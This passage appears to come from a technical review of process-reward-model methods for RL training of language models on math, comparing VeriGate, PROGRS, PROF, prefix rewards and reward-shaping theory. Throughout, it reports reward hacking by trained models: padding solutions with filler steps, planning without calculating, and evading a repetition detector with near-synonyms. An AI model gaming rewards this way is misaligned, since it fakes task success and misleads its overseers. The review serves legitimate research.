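VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. If every answer is wrong, it switches to step scores from a PRM. If every answer is right, it does nothing, on the grounds that the model has already solved the problem.

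In an all-wrong group, each step is credited with its own score and the scores of all the steps after it:

future sum of a step = its score + the scores of all later steps

advantage of a step = (future sum − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are computed over every step of every solution in the group. The table shows an example with made-up scores for a group of two wrong solutions.

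| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution: score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Future sum | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Advantage | +1.88 | +0.29 | −1.12 |
| Second solution: score | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Future sum | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Advantage | +0.29 | −0.41 | −0.94 |

Training reinforces the promising opening of the first solution and discourages its bad last step. However, the second solution's first step, which scored 0.4, gets the same advantage as the first solution's second step, which scored 0.8. Early steps tend to get higher advantages because they have more scores left to add up.

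The paper proves that multiplying every future sum in a group by the same positive number, or shifting them all by the same amount, doesn't change the advantages. It presents this as protection against reward hacking, because a writing style that raises all the sums equally wouldn't increase any advantage.

This result applies only when every future sum shifts by the same amount, which requires changing the score of each solution's last step and no other. If a style adds 0.1 to the score of every step, the first future sum rises by 1.0 in a ten-step solution and by 0.5 in a five-step one, so the longer solution gains. The result also doesn't apply to a trick that appears in only some of the solutions, as a trick would when a model first discovers it. Ordinary GRPO already has the same property for whole-solution rewards.

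The experiments are better evidence for the gate. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the averages are calculated from the six benchmark scores. "PRM only" multiplies a solution's step scores into a single reward and ignores the verifier. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
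| GRPO | 39.8 | 15.1 | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 44.4 | 15.7 | 26.6 |
| PRM only | 14.2 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| PRM only, with gate | 39.6 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without gate | 34.0 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without future sums | 38.4 | 21.7 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 41.6 | 27.7 | 27.8 |

Adding the gate to PRM-only training raises MATH-500 accuracy from 14.2% to 39.6%. The gain shows how much training without the verifier hurt accuracy, but it only brings the model back to the level of plain GRPO. The gated PRM reward gives every step in a solution the same advantage, yet it does better on average than VeriGate without future sums, which scores steps separately. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore seems to come from having some signal in groups where every answer is wrong, and less from step-level credit.

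The VeriGate abstract reports an improvement of about 20% over GRPO. This is the average of the relative gains on six benchmarks, including an 84% gain on AMC. The AMC percentages are consistent with a set of 83 problems, of which VeriGate solved about ten more than GRPO. VeriGate's average accuracy was 3.0 points higher than GRPO's and 1.2 points higher than Dr. GRPO's, though Dr. GRPO did better on MATH-500. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the reported gain is 12%, but most of it comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, or one more problem out of 30. That model's average accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

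Another experiment used only the 2,969 MATH problems on which every attempt had failed after one pass of GRPO. After training on these problems, accuracy on MATH-500 was 20.0% with GRPO, 35.0% with VeriGate and 36.4% with the PRM only, so the step scores supplied a signal that the verifier could not. VeriGate's solutions also seemed less tailored to the PRM used in training. That PRM gave them a score of 0.20 and a different PRM gave them 0.14, while solutions from PRM-only training scored 0.51 and 0.03. But both models got fewer than 2% of answers right in this comparison.

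VeriGate's main weakness is that it relies on the PRM for the hardest problems, where the PRM is least reliable. The paper's plots show that PRM scores match correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder sets. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes two ways to get a signal without a PRM from groups where every solution is wrong. One replaces a failed solution with a stored correct solution to the same problem. The other replaces the group mean with a fixed baseline of 0.1, so every failed solution gets a negative advantage.

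### Ranking wrong answers against each other

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use process scores in every group but adjust them for wrong answers. Their method, PROGRS, gives each solution one process score and computes

advantage = outcome advantage + λ × adjusted process score

where λ sets the weight of the process score. A right solution keeps its original score. A wrong solution's score is reduced by the average score of the wrong solutions in its group, so the adjusted scores of the wrong solutions always add up to zero.

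In the PROGRS example, a model has to maximise (wx + xy + yz) ÷ (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumes that all four numbers are equal and answers 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5) ÷ 4, about 0.81. The argument is tidy and gets a process score of 0.736. PROGRS subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions in the same group, 0.643, which reduces the bonus to 0.093.

With λ = 1, the solutions A to D from the first section would get advantages of +1.9, +1.3, −0.7 and −1.3. If every answer is wrong, a solution with an above-average score still gets a positive advantage, so PROGRS can also reinforce a plausible but wrong solution. But PROGRS adds the process term after normalisation, so small differences in score stay small. In the earlier all-wrong group with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the best-scoring solution gets +0.3λ. The additive reward would give it +1.60 at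 any weight.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500 with eight solutions per problem, compared with 69.7% for outcome-only training with sixteen. Accuracy on AMC rose from 52.0% to 59.0%. Without the adjustment for wrong answers, PROGRS scored 67.8% on MATH-500, lower than outcome-only training. PROGRS also lowers a solution's score if its step scores fluctuate sharply within groups of three steps. Without this penalty, PROGRS scored 71.8%.

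With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS scored 81.5% on MATH-500, against 77.3% for the better outcome-only baseline, but it fell behind on AMC, 57.0% to 66.0%. These comparisons count only the solutions sampled and leave out the computation needed to run the PRM.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues explain the benefit of centring as a reduction in noise. They argue that subtracting the average leaves the expected gradient (the average direction of the training update) unchanged. Subtracting a constant from the reward of *every* solution does have this property, because the gradients of the log probabilities average to zero over everything the model might write. PROGRS subtracts it only from wrong solutions, and over those alone

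expected sum of ∇ ln P(solution) = sum of ∇ P(solution) = ∇ P(wrong answer)

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and the expected sum counts right solutions as zero. The result is the gradient of the chance of being wrong. This is not zero unless training cannot change the model's accuracy.

To see the difference, suppose a model has one adjustable parameter, the log odds of a right answer, and answers correctly with probability 0.2. The gradient of an answer's log probability is then +0.8 if the answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong. Over all answers, the average gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. If only wrong answers count, the average is −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16.

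Centring therefore acts roughly like a penalty on each wrong answer, equal to λ times the average process score of wrong solutions. That average was about 0.56 in the paper's data. The bias is in a useful direction, but it means some of the gain attributed to better use of process scores may come from a stronger outcome reward. Training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers and no centring would test this.

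One of the paper's comparisons fits this explanation. With four solutions per problem, subtracting the average over the whole group, which is close to the case the argument covers, gave 63.8% on MATH-500, while centring only the wrong solutions gave 74.1%. But the two methods scored about the same on AMC.

### Choosing which solutions to train on

Ye and colleagues keep step scores out of the reward altogether. Their method, PROF, uses the scores to choose which solutions the model trains on, and then applies ordinary GRPO to those solutions with the outcome reward alone. In the main experiments it works as follows:

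1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the verifier separates the right ones from the wrong ones.
2. A PRM scores each step, and the average becomes the solution's process score. A large penalty applies to solutions with only one step or with 30 or more.
3. The method keeps four solutions, as close as possible to two right and two wrong.
4. Among the right solutions, it keeps those with the highest process scores.
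5. Among the wrong ones, it either chooses at random (PROF-Pos) or also uses the process scores, with the aim of discarding those that contain sound reasoning (PROF-Both).

If PROF-Both kept two of the solutions A to D, it would keep A and D, with advantages of +1 and −1. It would drop B, which has a right answer but weak reasoning, and C, which has a wrong answer but a high process score. Dropped solutions are neither rewarded nor punished, so if the PRM misjudges one of them, training loses an example, but the mistake does not directly reverse the sign of that solution's advantage.

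Ye and colleagues tested the filter on the solutions with correct final answers, 26.28% of which Claude had found to be flawed. Discarding the lower-scoring half removed 65.88% of the flawed solutions, whereas discarding half at random would remove about 50%. By the same figures, the filter also removed about 44% of the sound solutions, and about 18% of the solutions it kept were still flawed. The filter is a useful improvement but far from a reliable detector of bad reasoning.

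PROF also has few correct answers to choose from on hard problems. If only one or two of the eight answers are right, it keeps every correct one, however poor its reasoning. Flawed solutions are therefore most likely to get through the filter on these problems, where GRPO gives each correct answer a large advantage because so few are correct.

The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. "Blended" adds the average PRM score to the outcome reward.

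| Model | GRPO | Blended | PROF-Pos | PROF-Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The blended reward did worse than GRPO with all three models. During training with it, solutions grew longer and more repetitive, and the model's output lost almost all its variety. PROF avoided these problems. PROF-Pos beat GRPO every time, but PROF-Both did worse than GRPO on Llama, where the PRM scored text from a different model family.

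PROF sampled twice as many solutions as GRPO in these runs, which might explain some of its gain, but it still led by almost two points when Ye and colleagues compared the methods at equal total compute. Filtering at random gave only slightly better results than GRPO, so the PRM scores contributed something beyond the extra samples and the balance between right and wrong solutions.

The evidence on reasoning quality is more tentative. Claude found flawed reasoning in 6% of correct test answers after PROF, compared with 8% after GRPO. Ye and colleagues estimated step values on problems that both the PROF and GRPO models had answered correctly. The values were 9.2% to 37.4% higher for PROF across the five benchmarks. This means PROF's partial solutions were easier to finish correctly, but not necessarily that more of their steps were valid.

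Filtering, like a correctness gate, still favours correct solutions whose style inflates the PRM's score. Ye and colleagues found that as they sampled more solutions for every four they kept, accuracy rose and then fell. They attribute this to a trade-off between better reasoning and reward hacking. PROF-Pos held up longer, through 12 samples, probably because it applies the PRM only to solutions with correct answers.

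### Crediting the steps before the first error

Liu and colleagues use the PRM for a narrower task, which is to find the first wrong step in a solution with a wrong answer. They call the steps before it the good prefix. A good prefix earns half as much as a correct solution, and everything from the first error onward earns nothing. The advantage of each token is

1 − m in a right solution

0.5 − m in the rewarded prefix of a wrong solution

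−m in the rest of a wrong solution

where m is the average reward per solution. A wrong solution counts toward m as 0.5 times the share of its tokens that earn the prefix reward. The method does not divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose the PRM accepts the first 80% of solution C and none of D. The four solutions then average 1, 1, 0.4 and 0, so m = 0.6. The correct solutions get +0.4, C's good prefix gets −0.1, and C's error and all of D get −0.6. Training still slightly discourages the good prefix because half the group did better. If all four answers were wrong and only C had a good prefix, m would be 0.1. The prefix would get +0.4 and the error −0.1, so the model would learn mostly from the prefix. Liu and colleagues raise any negative advantage on a good prefix to zero when they train their strongest starting model.

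To show that these openings are worth keeping, the researchers tested a partly trained model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. On eight problems, all 32 complete attempts failed, but at least one continuation from a good opening succeeded. However, they sampled 32 continuations from each opening, so a problem could get up to 1,024 new tries, and the extra tries alone could explain the result. A model with a 1 in 300 chance of success on each try would fail all of its first 32 attempts 90% of the time, but succeed at least once in 1,024 tries 97% of the time.

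Liu and colleagues illustrate the potential benefit with a theoretical problem that has H steps, two choices at each step and only one correct path. With outcome rewards alone, the number of samples needed to learn the path grows at least as fast as 2^H ÷ H. With prefix rewards, it grows roughly in proportion to H, apart from a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes that the scorer always recognises the correct path, that every valid step leads towards the solution, and that there is only one way to solve the problem.

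In practice, they treat the first step with a PRM score below 0.8 as the error. They chose this threshold using 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench, where it located the error exactly in 63.2% of solutions, too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%, and found no error in 4.5%. Marking the error too late is harmful because it rewards a wrong step, while marking it too early only means that some good steps earn nothing, as in GRPO.

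The first version of the reward also encouraged the model to write more steps. The prompt asked for numbered steps, and if the model split a large step containing an error into smaller ones, more of its text counted as part of the good prefix. In one example, the model wrote 26 steps for a short algebra problem. To counter this, Liu and colleagues withheld the reward from the end of each good prefix, over a stretch as long as the problem statement. A model trained this way solved the same problem in four steps.

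The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without standard deviation | Blended | Prefix reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

The second column is the fairest comparison, because the prefix reward does not divide by the standard deviation either. The prefix reward beats it by 1.0 to 1.5 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the gain comes from one of the eight benchmarks, a 2025 mathematics contest. The blended baseline is weak because it gives the PRM score a weight of 0.8 and correctness only 0.2, so wrong solution C would earn 0.64 and right solution B only 0.44.

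The size of the prefix reward matters too. For Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy was about the same when the reward for a good prefix was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but fell to 33.0% at 0.9, below GRPO. At 0.9, a wrong solution with a long good prefix gets nearly as much reward as a right one.

In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a general language model instead of a PRM to find the first mistake. They set the positive reward for the text before it to zero, because rewarding that text encouraged longer solutions. The correct opening of a wrong solution is then punished less than the rest. Given a correct reference solution, the three judge models they tested placed the first mistake an average of 1.2 to 3.8 sentences away from where human annotators did.

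*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does not reward the prefix itself. In one version, the model looks for the first error in its own failed solution, then writes a new group of solutions from just before that point. The verifier checks their final answers, so a prefix that sounds good but doesn't lead to a correct answer gets no reward. This takes more sampling, and a group in which every continuation fails still gives no training signal.

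All of these methods treat the first error as a boundary, although a later step may not depend on it. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to buy a lotion of a certain size and scent below a certain price. If the agent picks body wash by mistake, it loses credit for its work on size and scent, but not for checking the price. The method tracks which requirements depend on which, and restores the credit if the agent corrects its mistake. It needs a model to label every step and a map of the dependencies, which is easier to draw up for shopping than for an unfamiliar proof.

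Prefix rewards also don't address errors in solutions with right answers, because Liu and colleagues run the PRM only on solutions with wrong answers. *C3* (2026) addresses such errors in multi-turn tasks. Where it detects a fault in text with a positive advantage, it makes that advantage negative and leaves the advantages in the rest of the solution unchanged.

### How the methods treat each kind of group

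| Method | Right and wrong answers | All right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGate | Outcome reward only | No signal | Ranks steps by the scores from that point on |
| PROGRS | Outcome reward plus process scores, centred for wrong answers | Reinforces every solution, in proportion to its score | Reinforces solutions with above-average scores |
| PROF | Outcome reward on selected solutions | No signal | No signal |
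| *Save the Good Prefix* | Outcome reward plus partial credit for good prefixes | No signal | Reinforces good prefixes and discourages what follows |

Only PROGRS and PROF treat correct solutions with flawed reasoning differently from those with sound reasoning. PROGRS gives the flawed ones a smaller positive advantage, and PROF may leave them out of training. VeriGate and the prefix method reward them in full, so they do little to stop a model from reaching right answers through bad reasoning, although they can help it solve more problems.

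When every solution in a group is wrong, PROF is the only one of the four methods that cannot reinforce a plausible but wrong solution, but the model also learns nothing from that group. The prefix method limits the risk by giving no credit to the error, as long as the PRM finds it. VeriGate and PROGRS depend more on the PRM's exact scores because they use them to rank wrong solutions or their steps.

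There is little evidence on which method works best. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues compare PROGRS with PROF's published results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. PROGRS scored higher on four benchmarks, including AMC (60.5% vs. 49.1%), and lower on Minerva (22.4% vs. 30.0%). The two models were trained on different data, and the researchers call the comparison only indicative. PROF and VeriGate could be combined, since PROF changes training only in groups with some right answers and VeriGate only in groups with none.

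## Does the way step scores are added up decide what gets rewarded?

Suppose a PRM scores ten steps in one solution at 0.6 each and four steps in another at 0.9 each. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the long solution gets 6.0 and the short one 3.6, so the model gains by writing more steps, even mediocre ones. The table compares the sum with four other rules. Its fourth column shows the effect of adding one easy step, scoring 0.95, to the short solution.

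| Rule | Ten steps at 0.6 | Four steps at 0.9 | Short solution plus an easy step | Behaviour it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6.0 | 3.6 | 4.55 | Writing more steps |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.91 | Diluting weak steps with easy ones |
| Product | 0.006 | 0.656 | 0.623 | Merging steps |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Avoiding any step that might score badly |
| Last step | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Ending well, whatever came before |

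Only the sum gives the long solution a higher reward, but a model can exploit the other rules too. Three steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 average 0.70, and adding six more steps at 0.9 raises the average to 0.82 without fixing the bad step. The product falls with every step that scores below 1, so a model can raise it by merging steps. If it merged the ten steps into two and the PRM still gave each of them 0.6, the product would rise from 0.006 to 0.36. Extra steps can't raise the minimum, but the model is then safest writing little that the PRM could mark down. If only the last step's score counts, earlier errors matter only if they lower that score.

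### Padding under a sum

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learned to pad its solutions. The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO, giving a reward of 5 for a right answer and adding the PRM's score for each step. Six steps scoring 0.9 each therefore earned more reward than a right answer. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote some sensible steps, then many more containing only a single word or an emoji. The filler steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2 in the published example, but every score was positive, so each extra step raised the total, which reached 146.42. Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, while training with only the answer reward raised it to 30.6%.

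The researchers tested two common remedies on artificially padded solutions, and both failed. With a fixed penalty for each step, some padded solutions still scored higher than the original. Dividing the reward by length also failed when the researchers repeated the last sentence enough times.

They proposed two other rules. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so good steps get zero and bad ones get a negative reward. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's, so the intermediate scores cancel and the total is the first step's score. Using both raised accuracy to 31.4%, less than a point above training on answers alone, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the damage that the plain sum had done.

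### Valuing a step by the worst score still to come

Researchers often use the minimum when a PRM chooses among finished solutions. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should use it too. Their method, PURE, gives each step the following return:

up to and including the worst step: the lowest score from this step to the end

after the worst step: 0

To get these values from ordinary training code, they first transform the scores:

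transformed score = score × e^(−score ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(−score ÷ T) over all steps)

The transformed scores add up to a weighted average of the original scores, so the total can never exceed the highest original score, however many steps there are. When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. The table uses made-up scores and T = 0.1, the value in the main experiments. Bad steps can have negative scores here.

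| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Return under the sum | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Transformed score | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Return under PURE | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Before any baseline is subtracted, summing the step scores reinforces steps 1 and 3 and barely discourages the error in step 2. PURE discourages step 1 as much as the error, on the grounds that step 1 led the model to it. This is a drawback if step 1 was sound. Liu and colleagues do the opposite and reward good prefixes.

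Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the step scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, even when a verifier also checked the answers to a tenth of the problems. By training step 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step score instead, training remained stable for more than 200 training steps. The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run.

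| Model | Before training | Verifier only | PRM only, minimum | PRM, plus verifier on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The PRM alone roughly matched the verifier, and runs that used it needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The setting favoured the PRM, which had learned from human labels on problems from the same dataset. The largest gain from combining the two rewards was with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose average score was 5.0 points higher than with the verifier alone, but 4.5 of those points came from AMC23. That benchmark has only 40 problems, of which the combined version solved 33 and the verifier-only version 24.

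The remaining failures show that much depends on details other than the minimum. When step scores were summed, models learned to plan without solving, because the PRM scored planning highly and the sum magnified its advantage. In one example, the model divides a trigonometry problem into seven steps, such as converting cotangents to tangents, but never calculates anything. A different failure came from an unsuitable baseline, which subtracted an average reward at every step and so penalized solutions with more steps. The model stopped writing the double line breaks that separated steps, so the PRM treated a whole solution as one step.

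Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually ended in empty or irrelevant replies, even when training used the minimum step score. A better rule for combining scores does not make the scores reliable. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report models that earned PRM rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

Checking answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this outcome in the main experiments, but the verifier could also reward bad solutions. In a separate run with Qwen2.5-7B and doubled process rewards, until step 360 only wrong solutions were highly repetitive. At step 361, some long, repetitive solutions reached the right answer and the verifier gave them full reward, and by step 365 training had collapsed.

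Cheng and colleagues blame these wrongly rewarded samples. They tried giving the samples no reward, but this did little to help because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that their repetition detector missed. The PRM also missed the repetition because its training data contained no such patterns.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning had this problem long before it was applied to language models. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist got a bonus for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts, and that giving a bonus only once can still change which attempt gets the most reward.

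Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this. It assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. In written reasoning, a state is the problem together with the steps so far. The bonus for each step is

bonus = γ × potential of the next state − potential of the present state

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. Their theorem is that adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged (a policy is the learner's rule for choosing its next action). The potential can be any function of the state, even a poor guide to progress. They also show that any other bonus can make a worse policy come out best, unless one knows more about the task.

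The theorem holds because the potentials cancel. Take γ = 1 and a three-step solution whose potential is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after step 1, 0.4 after step 2 and 0 at the end. The three bonuses are

(0.7 − 0.5) + (0.4 − 0.7) + (0 − 0.4) = −0.5

Every solution to the same problem gets a total bonus of −0.5, regardless of which steps it takes or how many. Padding that doesn't change the potential earns nothing, and a cyclist who rides in a circle loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Because the bonus shifts every solution's total reward by the same amount, it preserves the ranking of all policies, including imperfect ones.

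This works only if the final state has a potential of zero. If the solution above had ended with a potential of 0.9, its bonuses would have totalled +0.4, while a solution ending at 0.2 would have received −0.3. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Starting from a potential of 0, with no discount, the learner gets a total of 110 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so it favors the ending with no reward of its own.

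A PRM scores the last step like any other, so using its scores as potentials breaks this condition unless the final score is replaced with zero. Retraining the PRM is less of a problem, because the guarantee also covers potentials that change over time, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains.

### Rewarding progress instead of value

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to argue that a process reward should measure the change in value from one step to the next, not the value itself. Suppose a solution starts with a 0.5 chance of success. Step 1 raises the chance to 0.7, step 2 restates the question and leaves it at 0.7, and step 3 gives the right answer and raises it to 1.

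| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 (restatement) | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Change in value | +0.2 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

Another restatement would add 0.7 to the first total and nothing to the second. Setlur and colleagues saw this problem in training. They measure value using continuations from a separate model, called the prover. When they used values from strong provers as rewards, the trained models only rephrased the question.

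The change in value has the same form as a potential-based bonus, except that the final potential is not always zero. For a complete solution, the value is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The changes over a whole solution therefore add up to correctness minus the starting value, and adding this sum to the outcome reward only gives correctness more weight.

If each step received credit for all the changes still to come, it would get correctness minus the value just before the step. This is the outcome reward with a different baseline, so on average it would teach the model nothing new. Setlur and colleagues instead credit a step only with its own change:

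credit for a step = the current model's chance of success after it + α × the prover's change in success across it

where α is a weight. If the prover is the model in training, the average update still points in the same direction as with outcome rewards alone. (VinePPO does measure the model's own progress, but its purpose is to make the credit less noisy.) A different prover adds information, but it can also favour steps that do not help the model being trained, so the theorem no longer protects the best policy.

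A useful prover must succeed more often after good steps than after bad ones. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% after a bad one, a gap of 15 points. A prover that makes four attempts and succeeds if any of them is right would succeed 59% of the time after the good step and 19% after the bad one, a gap of 40 points. With 32 attempts, it would succeed almost 100% and 81% of the time, a gap of only 19 points. Four attempts also worked best when Setlur and colleagues used the scores to guide search.

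For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues trained a PRM to predict the prover's progress and tested it on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards, and training reached a given accuracy about six times as fast. The smaller model was the better prover for both, even though the models in training soon overtook it. These gains are in the accuracy of final answers, which the method is designed to increase. They did not design the reward to measure whether steps are valid, because they argue that a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to find an answer.

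Other methods use the same form but lack the full guarantee. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, rewards the change in a trial answer's correctness from before a tool call to after it. The paper acknowledges that GRPO's normalisation and approximate values rule out an end-to-end guarantee. *SHAPE* (2026) makes the discount depend on length, so that long stretches of reasoning without progress reduce the reward.

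### Why a correctness-gated bonus is different

With w = 1, the gated reward gives correct solutions A and B bonuses of 0.9 and 0.3. A potential-based bonus would give both the same total, so the gated bonus cannot be potential-based.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim that a gated reward preserves the set of best policies. Their reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.8 + 0.2q for a right one, where q is a score for reasoning quality between 0 and 1. Their proof sets the potential to q if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. But a potential can depend only on the text so far, and partway through a solution there is no final answer yet. The potential is also not zero at the end, so the quality score of the complete solution remains in the sum of the bonuses. That term must be zero for the proof to work.

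The claim is partly true. If the model can always reach a right answer, the policy with the highest gated reward always does so, and is therefore also among the best under the outcome reward. But a policy can be among the best under the outcome reward without being among the best under the gated one. For example, a policy that always gives right answers with q = 0.3 gets a gated reward of only 0.86, compared with 0.98 for q = 0.9. If the model cannot always be right, it may get a higher gated reward by trading accuracy for quality, giving up as many as a fifth of its right answers at these weights.

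Despite the error in the proof, the method raised average accuracy across three models by 2.0 to 3.9 points over training with the verifier alone, on both mathematics and broader science and reasoning benchmarks. A gate is meant to favour better reasoning among right answers, so it has to change the ranking.

### Making PRM rewards cancel

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt two shaping methods to PRMs and state that both preserve the best policy. The simpler one, generalized reward matching (GRM), applies

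adjusted reward = step reward − average step reward in the same solution

The adjusted rewards in any solution add up to zero, so the solution's total reward depends only on its final answer. The other method, ADOPS, changes PRM rewards only where they would alter which solutions are best. It raises the totals of correct solutions where necessary and keeps the totals of wrong solutions just below them.

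The researchers tested the methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 exam questions from many subjects. Each line of reasoning has a label of +1 or −1, and a right final answer adds 1 to the total. The table shows how often right and wrong solutions had the highest total for their question, as a percentage of all solutions.

| Reward | Right, highest | Right, not highest | Wrong, highest | Wrong, not highest |
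|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plus sum of labels | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

The clearest evidence of a problem with the plain sum is the 3.2% of solutions that were wrong but scored highest. Many of the right solutions in the second column may have lost to other right solutions with more approved lines. Delta's figure is also hard to interpret. Delta adds the first line's label to correctness, so a solution with a good first line gets 2 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. A wrong solution can therefore come first only if no right solution to that question has a good first line, which includes any question where every stored solution is wrong.

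GRM's perfect result follows from its formula, which always gives right solutions a total of 1 and wrong ones 0. Forbes and colleagues did not train a model with either method, and it is not obvious how GRM would work in practice. Suppose a solution's three lines have labels of +1, +1 and −1, which GRM changes to +0.67, +0.67 and −1.33. GRPO with one reward per solution would add these up to zero, so the PRM would have no effect.

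A method that credits each line with the rewards from that line onward would give 0, −0.67 and −1.33, which singles out the bad line. But the guarantee does not cover this way of assigning credit. Ordinarily, a learner can ignore rewards from before a step because the step cannot affect them. Under GRM, a step can affect earlier rewards because every adjusted reward depends on the average for the whole solution.

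### What the guarantee leaves out

The shaping theorem is about which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that in Q-learning, where a learner estimates the future reward from each action, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial estimates. If the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Müller and Kudenko (2025) also found that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial estimates and the size of the task's own rewards. Language model training typically stops well short of the best policy, so two rewards with the same best policy can still produce different models.

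The theorem also assumes that the original reward defines success. If that reward depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one, and a potential-based bonus cannot change that. Giving the flawed solution less reward requires a bonus that changes how solutions are ranked, and the model can then gain by exploiting errors in the PRM's scores.

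## What do models learn when step scores are the training target?

In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a study of how far a model can exploit such errors. They edited finished solutions to see which changes affect a PRM's score, then trained a model with that score as its only reward.

### Changes of style and changes of logic

The solutions came from ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step. GPT-4o edited them in eight ways, four that keep the reasoning intact and four that break it. Two 7-billion-parameter PRMs scored each solution before and after the edits. Skywork's PRM predicts the chance of success, so the researchers used the score of the last step. Qwen's PRM is meant to detect the first wrong step, so they used the lowest score of any step. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

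| Edit | Qwen's PRM | Skywork's PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Cut words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
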